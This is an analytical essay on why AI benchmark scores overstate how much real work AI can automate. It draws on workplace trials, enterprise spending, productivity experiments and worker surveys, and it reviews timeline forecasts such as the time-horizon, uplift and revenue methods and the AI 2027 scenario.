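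Epoch AI tried a less demanding way to cover the whole field. It listed more than sixty tasks involved in research at a leading AI company and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Repeating the ratings would give a trend that includes work nobody has turned into a test. But the ratings are still opinions, and raters who don't know a task well may rely on the benchmark scores the ratings are meant to supplement.

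### Shops, a café and a keyboard

Some researchers test AI outside any employer's normal work. CRUX, a research collaboration, runs evaluations in real settings "where success cannot be neatly specified or automatically graded", in its words as quoted in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). CRUX also collects one-off experiments like Ho's.

Such evaluations use small samples, and researchers often step in to help the agent and read its logs afterwards, according to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. Stepping in can prevent misleading failures. If a website stopped an agent with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, a benchmark would record a failure even if the agent could have done the rest of the job. A person can solve the puzzle and let the agent continue. But another researcher might help more or less, which makes results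 hard to compare.

Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in an office, and the AI-run Andon Café is a similar trial. A business's accounts work almost like an automatic grader because they show whether it makes money, and its customers behave in ways that a folder of files can't reproduce. But the accounts take months to become informative, and a café can lose money because of its location or the weather. As with the manager's team, nobody can rerun those months with a different model and the same customers.

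A more informal trial gave a more favourable impression. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. Mollick knew of no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six playable games, which worked on the first try. Mollick also asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of attention a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople about park and water projects before bidding opens. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues.

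Mollick concludes that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with important gaps. This conflicts less with Epoch AI's verdict than it seems to, because the two apply different standards. A games console made from a keyboard is impressive if it works at all, but work on Epoch AI's tasks has to meet every requirement. Mollick could test the business plan in a similar way by measuring how much money it had made after a year.

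### Who grades, and how hard they try

In METR's study of software fixes, the maintainers reviewed both human and AI fixes without knowing which were which, and they rejected about a third of the human ones. Ho's trial had no human-written articles for comparison, and Ho knew that Claude had written the article. People who expect mistakes tend to find them. Graders may also have a personal stake in the result. In Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?*, a writer for the technology newsletter admits to starting such tests out of anxiety about job prospects.

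The best models' score of 65% in Epoch AI's trial would be easier to interpret next to the score of a typical human first draft. Ho usually gets many comments from colleagues before publishing, so human drafts probably miss some requirements too. If they met 90% of the rubric, the best models would be 25 points behind people instead of 35. Epoch AI could measure this by mixing a few unlabelled human drafts with the AI drafts, although staff might recognise their colleagues' style.

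In the essay on reasoning benchmarks for Epoch AI, Burnham suggests submitting AI work to venues where people's work is already judged. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. Burnham proposes doing the same with law review articles and short-story contests. This would provide experienced judges and human work to compare with the AI's. But the objection that Kirgis and colleagues raise against conferences applies here too, so the organisers would have to publish every AI entry, including the failures.

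The small number of employers is harder to fix. Epoch AI ran most of the trials described here, and Platformer is a similar workplace. Platformer's writer first built an agent to write one section of the newsletter, which "went pretty well". About six months later, he gave Claude Fable 5 the editor's job. Both organisations write about technology, produce digital documents, and employ people who are used to working with AI, so their results may not apply to a hospital or a law firm. Ho would like economists, lawyers and others to each test AI on three of their regular tasks and publish the results. If 100 lawyers did this, they would produce 300 tasks, more than GDPx has across all its fields, but each lawyer would apply a different standard.

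The effort people put into getting good results from AI also varies greatly. Mollick gave Fable 5.2 a single prompt for the launch video, Ho spent up to an hour per task, and Owen and Bye provided thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Ho acknowledges that some users could get much more out of the same models, and mentions the elaborate set-up used by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. A failure after half an hour therefore doesn't show that AI can't do the task. It may still realistically indicate what an office would get today, because an employee who spends two hours getting an agent to do a two-hour task saves no time.

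To measure a trend, keeping the amount of effort constant between trials matters more than what that amount is. A forecaster would learn more about the rate of progress from repeating Ho's three tasks with current models and the same hour of effort than from trying three new tasks.

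## Usage data, productivity experiments and surveys

Ho's three tasks and the eleven that followed all came from one office. Far more people have tried using AI to do their work but haven't reported the results. They kept paying for some uses and dropped others, and their spending is evidence about VALUE, the claim that easily benchmarked skills are worth less.

### What businesses pay for

Programming is among the easiest kinds of work to benchmark, and it brings in more AI revenue than any other use that has been measured separately. This is the strongest evidence against VALUE. The latest estimates come from *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Businesses have spent $34.0 billion on AI coding tools this year, out of $77.3 billion on all AI applications (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion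 this year*). They spent another $25.0 billion on general-purpose chatbots, which leaves $18.3 billion for everything else.

Menlo based these figures on a survey of nearly 400 US executives and its own analysis of the market. Ramp handles companies' payments, so it can see what they actually bought. In Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Engineers presumably used some of it for other work, such as writing emails, but that share would have to be large to change the overall pattern.

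Coding's share of Anthropic's revenue is harder to work out. Claude Code brings in about a fifth of the total. In February, its annualised revenue was over $2.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026), out of $14 billion for the whole company (Axios, *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation*, 2026). By June, Claude Code had passed $14 billion, and the company total reached about $65 billion at the end of July (Huxiu, *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓*, 2026). Coding's real share must be higher, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for its models by use (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic's IPO*), and some of those businesses build their own coding tools.

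Records of use show a similar concentration, at least for Claude. Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations for the March edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of what people do with its models. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations, which Anthropic puts at 4% of US jobs, made up 35% of conversations on its consumer site. By contrast, OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) puts programming at about 4% of messages from consumer accounts. Coding dominates what businesses buy, but most people use chatbots for other things.

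Revenue is an imperfect measure of what work is worth because it also depends on how well AI does the work. AI may sell so well to programmers because code is easy to check, which made AI good at programming. The $34 billion therefore can't show that programming is worth more than management, but it does show that an easily benchmarked skill can be worth a great deal, which the simple version of VALUE rules out. Wage data also support this conclusion. The average task on Claude's consumer site belonged to occupations that pay $47.90 an hour, well above the typical US job.

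Spending also understates how much AI does, because prices keep falling. Ramp found that the average price of a million tokens (the units of text that models process) fell by 21% in a month, and that engineering teams' spending stalled while their usage rose. Inc. Russia cites figures from Jellyfish, which sells tools to software teams, showing that spending on coding agents has risen tenfold since January but is still only about 2% of engineering costs. By contrast, $34 billion is about 14% of US software developers' total earnings. Much of that money may come from abroad, or from a few firms that spend far more than Jellyfish's customers.

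### Is coding an exception?

Someone who believes VALUE can reply that programming is an exception to the general tendency, since most valuable work isn't easy to check.

Ramp's data give this reply some support. The top 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of them are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. These businesses spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 at the median firm. AI's commercial success has mostly been in one kind of work at one kind of company. SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?*, which used Menlo's figures for 2025, predicted that AI would struggle to sell wherever people can't quantify the improvement.

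The use that has grown fastest since then fits that prediction but doesn't support VALUE. Customer support teams' share of classified spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Firms can easily check support work by counting resolved complaints. Ease of checking may well explain where AI sells, but the two leading uses, programming and support, are at opposite ends of the pay scale. The $25 billion spent on chatbots is harder to explain by ease of checking, since much of it must go on writing and advice that nobody grades.

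Management is a better test because it is valuable and hard to benchmark. For the June edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. Managers were 23% of respondents, compared with 7% of US workers, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. So many managers use Claude, but mostly for tasks other than management. Many respondents, especially experienced ones, said AI can't exercise judgement or manage people.

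Slow adoption can't easily explain this, because these managers had already adopted AI. I'm still wary of the exact figures, because respondents chose whether to answer and the classifier may have labelled a manager's memo as another occupation's task. In-person work, such as calming down an angry engineer, also leaves no session to classify.

Science offers another comparison within a single well-paid occupation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes Anthropic's examination of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, but only an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. The scientists used AI most for data analysis, which is fairly easy to check, but rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

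Something similar may be happening within programming. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement, relative to technical expertise, than they did before. Junior programmers tend to get the well-specified tasks. If other firms follow, the easily checked part of programming will lose market value, as Catalini and colleagues' model predicts. But this evidence comes from one unusual company and covers hiring rather than wages.

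The evidence therefore supports VALUE more strongly within occupations than between them. Programming as a whole pays well and is easy to benchmark, but within a job, the parts that experienced people consider most important seem to be the hardest to test.

### Developers with and without AI

Revenue shows that people want AI, and a randomised experiment can show whether it helps them. In the best-known one, which ran from February to June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers choose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which they expected to finish in an hour or two. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and the developers had greatly overestimated how much it would speed them up.

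The best AI systems had a time horizon of about an hour at the time, so a forecaster might have expected a clear gain. A simple model shows how both results can be true. Suppose a developer spends a share *h* of the usual time instructing the AI and checking its work, and redoes the task by hand whenever the result is unusable. If *p* is the share of usable results, then

time with AI / time without = h + (1 − p).

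The developer takes 30% less time if half the results are usable and *h* is 0.2, but 19% more if none are usable and *h* is 0.19. In METR's pilot on 18 of these issues, its staff judged that none of the AI submissions they read was ready to use. Real developers can salvage parts of a failed attempt, so the model overstates the time lost, but it shows how a poor SCORE can cancel out a decent benchmark result.

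That trial is now dated, and METR had trouble repeating it. The follow-up began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes the true gain was larger but calls its data very weak evidence of the gain's size.

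The problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

An experiment can miss a large effect if developers withhold the tasks where AI would help most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI would cut three of them to one hour each and save 4% on the rest. If the developer withholds those three, the experiment would measure a saving of 4%, even though AI would save about 30% across all ten.

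A reanalysis gives some reason to doubt that the hidden gains were so large. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most was 25% faster. Developers could apparently tell which tasks would benefit, but the gains were modest. However, the tasks they expected AI to shorten most may be missing from the data.

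A participant in METR's first trial described a related bias in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. This developer submitted neatly packaged tasks and left out large, open-ended projects because they were harder to fit into the study. Benchmarks leave out the same kind of work. But the participant thought AI might have helped more on the open-ended projects, the opposite of what critics of benchmarks usually expect. AI may be better suited to starting a new project than to changing old code that its maintainers know very well.

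Earlier company experiments had found larger gains. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* collects several of them:

| Experiment | Result with AI |
|---|---|
| Early GitHub Copilot study, one clearly defined task | 55.8% faster |
| Field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company | About 26% more tasks completed |
| Randomised experiment at Google | Up to 20% faster |
| METR, early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer |

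The gains seem to shrink as the work becomes more realistic, but the studies also differed in the tools they used and the developers' experience. The number of completed tasks is an imperfect measure of output, because developers can split the same work into smaller tasks. All these studies used models far weaker than today's, so none of the percentages is a guide to current productivity.

### Customer service and email

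The customer service experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues had an unusually clear measure of output, issues resolved per hour. Support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 to 15% more, according to The Decoder, and the least experienced agents gained most. Support work is easy to count and modestly paid, so the result fits the recent rise in spending on support better than it fits any general rule about valuable work. This experiment also tested older models.

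In a later experiment, researchers followed 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 companies for six months. Those who actively used the AI tool spent about two hours less on email each week, a saving of 5% of a 40-hour week. The researchers found no clear evidence that they spent the saved time on other tasks. They may have taken a little longer over everything else, or gone home earlier, since they also did less work after hours. In either case, the time saved would barely have changed their employers' output figures.

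### What workers report

Experiments cover a few occupations, so evidence on the rest has to come from a survey. For Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed Americans in July about ten common tasks. Among workers who do each task, the share who use AI for it ranged from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing software. The share was 46% for analysing data and 39% for reading documents.

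AI usually does only part of a task. It did all or nearly all of the work for 10% of workers who design software, and for less than 7% of workers on every other task. Workers reported saving time on 37% of tasks where AI did part of the work and 53% of tasks where it did most or all. About one task in six now takes longer. Workers used 66% of AI's output with minor edits at most. METR's maintainers judged AI's bug fixes more harshly, but the workers chose what to give AI and judged the results themselves.

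Software comes first in this survey too, but its lead is much smaller than in the revenue figures. Record-keeping comes last, although a supervisor can check a record more easily than an analysis, so ease of checking can't be all that decides where people use AI. Firms may already have software that does the easy part of record-keeping.

People who build or study technology report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent claimed to work about three times as fast with AI, but to produce work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The difference makes sense if people spend some of the saved time on tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building a low-priority dashboard.

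These answers are probably too high. Respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 by March 2025, when AI was slowing down experienced developers in METR's trial. The two groups did different work, so the results don't directly contradict each other. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Even an accurate figure for time saved wouldn't show how much more work gets finished. If AI saved a scientist seven hours of a 40-hour week, and the scientist spent all seven on the same work, they would produce about 21% more that week. But AI may speed up an early stage of the work much more than a later one.

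Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and can test eight, so its backlog grows by two a month. With AI, it thinks of 15 and can test ten. It now tests 25% more hypotheses, but its backlog grows by five a month. A backlog can therefore grow faster even when AI is helping, so measuring how much more science gets done requires counting the tests.

### Why output lags behind scores

Benchmark scores have risen far faster than any measure of national output. Part of the explanation is that AI is still a small expense. Menlo puts business spending on deploying AI at $177 billion this year. Big Technology puts the total pay and benefits of US employees in 2025 at $15.7 trillion. Even if all the AI spending were American, it would equal about 1.1% of US pay and benefits.

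The Epoch AI survey suggests a similarly small effect. If 40% of workers use AI for a typical task, and 37% of those users get faster and a sixth get slower, then about 15% of all workers speed up on that task and 7% slow down. If those workers' task times fall or rise by 30%, total working time falls by 2.4%. A statistician could easily miss a drop that small among the year's other changes.

This arithmetic doesn't explain why use is so limited. Slow adoption is one possible explanation. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of respondents at large organisations were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Programmers have adopted agents much faster. In a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, reported in ITmedia's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地*, 90%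 used coding agents at work every week and 68% every day.

Some firms adopt AI within months of it becoming good enough. Claude Code's annualised revenue rose more than fivefold between February and June. Epoch AI links Claude Code's breakthrough to the point when AI could make a reasonable attempt at almost any coding task, and guesses that fast, reliable computer use would bring the next rise. This suggests that AI's limited ability had been holding back adoption at those firms, but it is weak evidence about the median company, which spends $16.32 per employee on AI.

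A *capability gap* could also limit use without showing up in benchmark scores, because many jobs need much more than a 50% success rate. Epoch AI calculated that requiring 99% success instead of 50% would shorten a model's time horizon roughly a hundredfold, so a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% could reliably handle tasks of only about ten minutes. This extrapolates far beyond METR's data, but Epoch AI's workplace trial also suggests a capability gap, since no model met the standard for employees even when given the context a newcomer would have.

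The burden of checking AI's work is clearest at Anthropic, where adoption has been fast. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, employees' agents were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Business Today reports that agents spend about 80% of session time waiting for a person, and that setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% to 22% of sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

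Another factor is *company organisation*. Big Technology cites Gartner surveys in which only 25% of procurement leaders had redesigned any roles because of AI, and 13% of chief information officers saw significant value from it. If an employee drafts a contract in an hour instead of a day, the firm gains very little when the contract still has to wait for a weekly approval meeting.

Poor measurement can hide real productivity gains or suggest gains that don't exist. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR estimated that AI progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed. The two figures cover different periods, but 45 times the code does not imply 45 times the value. In a Deloitte survey that The Decoder cites,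 60% of executives used activity counts like the amount of code written to measure productivity.

Each explanation predicts something different, so better data could separate them.

| Main cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Capability gap | Experts reject AI's work even when it has all the context and reviewing costs nothing |
| Slow adoption | Late adopters get the same gains as early ones soon after they start using the same model |
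| Checking costs | Work logs show that most of the time AI saves goes into reviewing its output |
| Company organisation | Output rises when a firm changes roles or approval steps, with no change of model |
| Poor measurement | Independent counts of finished, usable work rise while official output doesn't |

The burden of checking AI's work is hard to separate from a capability gap, because people check only as long as the AI makes mistakes that matter. A firm could separate them by randomly choosing which results get a full review and which get a quick look, then counting the errors that surface later. If the quick look misses almost no errors, the firm has been checking more than it needs to, but if it misses many, the model isn't good enough yet.

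The main cause of the gap probably differs between fields. Most programmers already use AI every day, so slow adoption can't explain much of the remaining gap in software. Anthropic's experience suggests that reviewing accounts for a large part of it. Managers also use AI, but seldom for managing, which looks more like a lack of ability or context than slow adoption. Record-keeping is easy to check, and three-quarters of workers in that field don't use AI at all, so slow adoption is the more likely explanation there, and benchmark scores may be a fair guide to what AI could already do.

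## How forecasters have handled the gap, and how their forecasts fared

Most forecasters accept that benchmarks leave out much of what people do at work, and their methods all allow for this in some way. Sometimes the allowance is an explicit number of months. More often, forecasters build it into their choice of target, such as the task length or revenue at which AI would count as having automated a job.

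### Extending the time horizon

The simplest method assumes that time horizons will keep doubling at a steady rate until they are long enough:

months until automation = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon).

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has used a version of this method to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months. It also cut the required horizon from three years of human work to one, because a new model was so impressive.

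The forecasters account for unmeasured work by requiring a long horizon. Few coding assignments take a year, so a one-year requirement allows for everything that makes real assignments harder than METR's tasks. If a year is 2,000 working hours and the horizon starts at 16 hours, it must double seven times, which would take 28 to 31 months. Reaching three years would take 34 to 38 months, so the forecasters' impression of one model took about half a year off the forecast.

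In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call the method serviceable but very weak. They don't know what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling will take less time than the last. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

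### Adding time for each gap

The "benchmarks and gaps" model behind AI 2027 made its allowance explicit. It estimated when AI would saturate a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, then added time for each way in which real work is harder, such as handling large bodies of code or working without constant feedback. The sizes of the gaps came mostly from the forecasters' judgement. The model also assumed that AI would speed up the research needed to close them. In simplified form,

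date = saturation date + (sum of the gaps / average research speed-up).

Suppose three gaps add 12, 9 and 15 months to a forecast at the normal pace of research, or three years in total. If AI makes research three times as fast, they add only one year. A forecaster can therefore make a generous allowance for messy work and then lose most of it by overestimating the speed-up.

Something like this seems to have happened. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the earlier model in December 2025, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than that model had. Much of the change came from expecting a smaller speed-up before then. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the original forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

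Eli Lifland, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, made a further adjustment based on instinct. The old model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was more than a year later, in 2030, to allow for unnoticed mistakes in the model.

### One task at a time

Ho's February essay for Epoch AI gave a forecast for each of the three tasks that AI had failed.

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
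|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the economic model's web page | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article on two sites | 10% | Mid-2028 |

For the web page, Ho started from METR's trend, with a horizon of about six hours that doubles twice a year, and guessed that the task would take a person several days. If that means four working days, or 32 hours, the trend reaches that length in about April 2027. Ho's date is six to eight months later, to allow for the job's many interacting parts.

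Ho's publishing forecast of mid-2028 is very close to what a constant discount would give. Dividing a five-hour horizon by the 40- to 100-fold gap for computer use leaves 3 to 7.5 minutes. At two doublings a year, the horizon reaches two hours, the length Ho requires for the job, between February and October 2028.

Ho found no trend to extend for the article and relied on "vibes-based forecasting". AI writing had improved a lot, but Ho gave more weight to AI companies' stronger reasons to work on coding. Nobody can tell how much of a judgement like this is an allowance for unmeasured work.

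Ho allows most for tasks outside the three. Ho expects AI to take over large parts of the job between 2027 and 2029, but expects the job to last a few years after that, as people move to the tasks AI still can't do. Ho warns that forecasters who treat a job as a single task will usually predict its automation too early.

### Uplift and revenue

A forecaster can avoid discounting benchmark scores by extending a measure of real work instead. In August, the AI Futures Project gave the most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the forecasters extend the amount above 1:

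months until automation = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put the current uplift at 2, its doubling time at 5 months and the required uplift at 20. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028.

Uplift already includes the time engineers lose to messy work, so the formula needs no separate allowance for it. But nobody has measured uplift well. Kokotajlo took a rough lower bound of 1.04 from METR's late-2025 trial, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. The formula gives 33 months if current uplift is 1.2, and 13 months if it is 4. The doubling time comes from the same staff surveys, which give about two months if taken at face value. Kokotajlo used a longer one, partly because the Claude model in the latest survey was ahead of the long-term trend and partly out of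 respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

The revenue method also starts from what people do with AI. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the leading developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about a year's progress. The forecasters extend that relationship, allow for slower growth of five to seven times a year, and guess how much annualised revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. If that figure were $1 trillion and the company now had $65 billion, it would get there in 1.4 to 1.7 years. If its revenue tripled each year instead, it would take 2.5 years.

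Customers won't keep paying for AI that only does well on tests, so revenue is some protection against SCORE. But the required revenue is a guess about a situation no company has been in. Revenue also depends on prices and computing capacity, and recent growth has been uneven. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. By November, the question had become why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled in speed, which thezvi (2026) covered in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

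Kokotajlo got similar dates for an automated coder from the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods. Their agreement is limited evidence for those dates, because he chose the inputs to all three. Overall forecasts differed far more between people than his did between methods. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

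### A speed-up at one lab

Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much earlier. They now think a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. This is the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

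Lifland and colleagues' largest single source was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the roughly twofold acceleration it found. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

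They then extended several trends. The trend in employees' own estimates of uplift gives mid-2028, the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. The full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate, and a later date if the simulations must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

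This still has the benchmark problem. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR measured the acceleration by scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

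Higher scores could also reflect a change in what Anthropic works on. If a company had devoted 45% of its effort to easily tested skills and raised that to 90%, progress on those skills might double without any faster research. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that doesn't rule out a shift of effort.

METR had other evidence, including interviews and staff surveys. Employees with access to the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but such estimates have been too high before. The case for a real speedup is decent, but because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't check how much of the speedup extends beyond well-defined tasks.

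### Why Patel changed sides and Erdil did not

The step from automating AI research to automating all white-collar work needs a separate argument, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has offered one. Earlier this year, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

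Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2024, models could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 one reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This autumn, an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Patel accepts that the gains have been largest where answers are easy to verify, and that AI has shown little sign of asking profound new questions. But AI companies need training methods that work, not profound questions, and they can test a method by running it.

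Patel argues that AI research is checkable enough to benefit from AI's faster improvement at checkable work, and that automated researchers can then fix what is missing elsewhere. In a later reply to critics, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still holds that models' inability to learn on the job limits them in ordinary office work.

The argument is weak where it claims that AI research is mostly checkable. In Owen and Bye's test, the models fell far short of a recent human method even though the test had a numerical score. Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run with a large amount of computing, and a small trial may not show whether a method will work at full scale. If those decisions are the bottleneck, solving well-posed problems quickly will help less than it did in mathematics.

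Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress than Kokotajlo does. According to Patel's summary of their disagreement in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

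They differ mainly in how likely they think a *software-only singularity* is. In this scenario, better AI makes AI research more productive, which produces still better AI, and the loop continues for a long time with roughly the same computing power and real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too limited to give it more than a 10 to 20% chance in the next three years.

AI can speed up research without producing an explosion if the difficulty of each new step of progress grows faster than researchers' productivity. Suppose the first step takes six months. If each step makes researchers 1.5 times as productive and the next step 1.2 times as hard, every step takes 20% less time than the one before, and any number of steps would take less than 30 months in total. If the two numbers are swapped, every step takes 25% longer than the one before, and the fifth alone takes about 15 months.

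METR's estimate doesn't settle which case applies, because a doubling of speed over one year could be the start of either one. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that supports Erdil's side. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last, and they estimate that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

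Erdil's longer-term forecast allows for continued progress in AI. For next year, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam (a large online games shop) and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Both are easy to check, so achieving them would be weak evidence about the 2040 date.

### Forecasts that were too fast and too slow

Some forecasts were too optimistic even about easily graded work. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, which was eight months of progress short at that year's doubling time of about 135 days. Models reached eight hours in 2026.

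AI 2027 is the most detailed forecast with a track record. When it was published in April 2025, lead author Kokotajlo's own median was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, so the scenario was faster than he expected. By January, he had said that progress was somewhat slower than the scenario and moved the prediction to "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. In August, the project estimated that progress was 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

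That grade partly reflects the benchmark problem. In an exchange on the newsletter Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that an earlier grade of 65% came mainly from things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Uplift, which is AI's effect on engineers and the measure closest to real work, was at 17% of the predicted level. Revenue was at 80%, though a reply said it had since overtaken the prediction.

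Anyone who expected quick automation once AI matched the professionals on GDPval was also too optimistic.

Other forecasts were too slow. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and surveys about AI, asked people to predict AI progress in 2025, and Ho reported that they significantly underestimated scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A survey scored on benchmarks can show how well people predict test results, but it is weak evidence of how well they judge automation. Ho's own starting point was also slow. Two doublings a year from six hours would have reached 16 hours in about October 2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview had reached 16 hours by May, with a wide margin of error.

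This year's acceleration surprised even people who follow such data closely. thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. In August, Lifland's extra allowance looked wise, as the 2030 date seemed better than the model's December 2028. By November, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, had moved from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

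AI performance on realistic work has also improved faster than the first results suggested. If the first two top scores on the Remote Labor Index were four months apart, extending a straight line through them would have given about 8% by November 2026. The actual score was 41.3%, although a better set-up may account for part of the rise.

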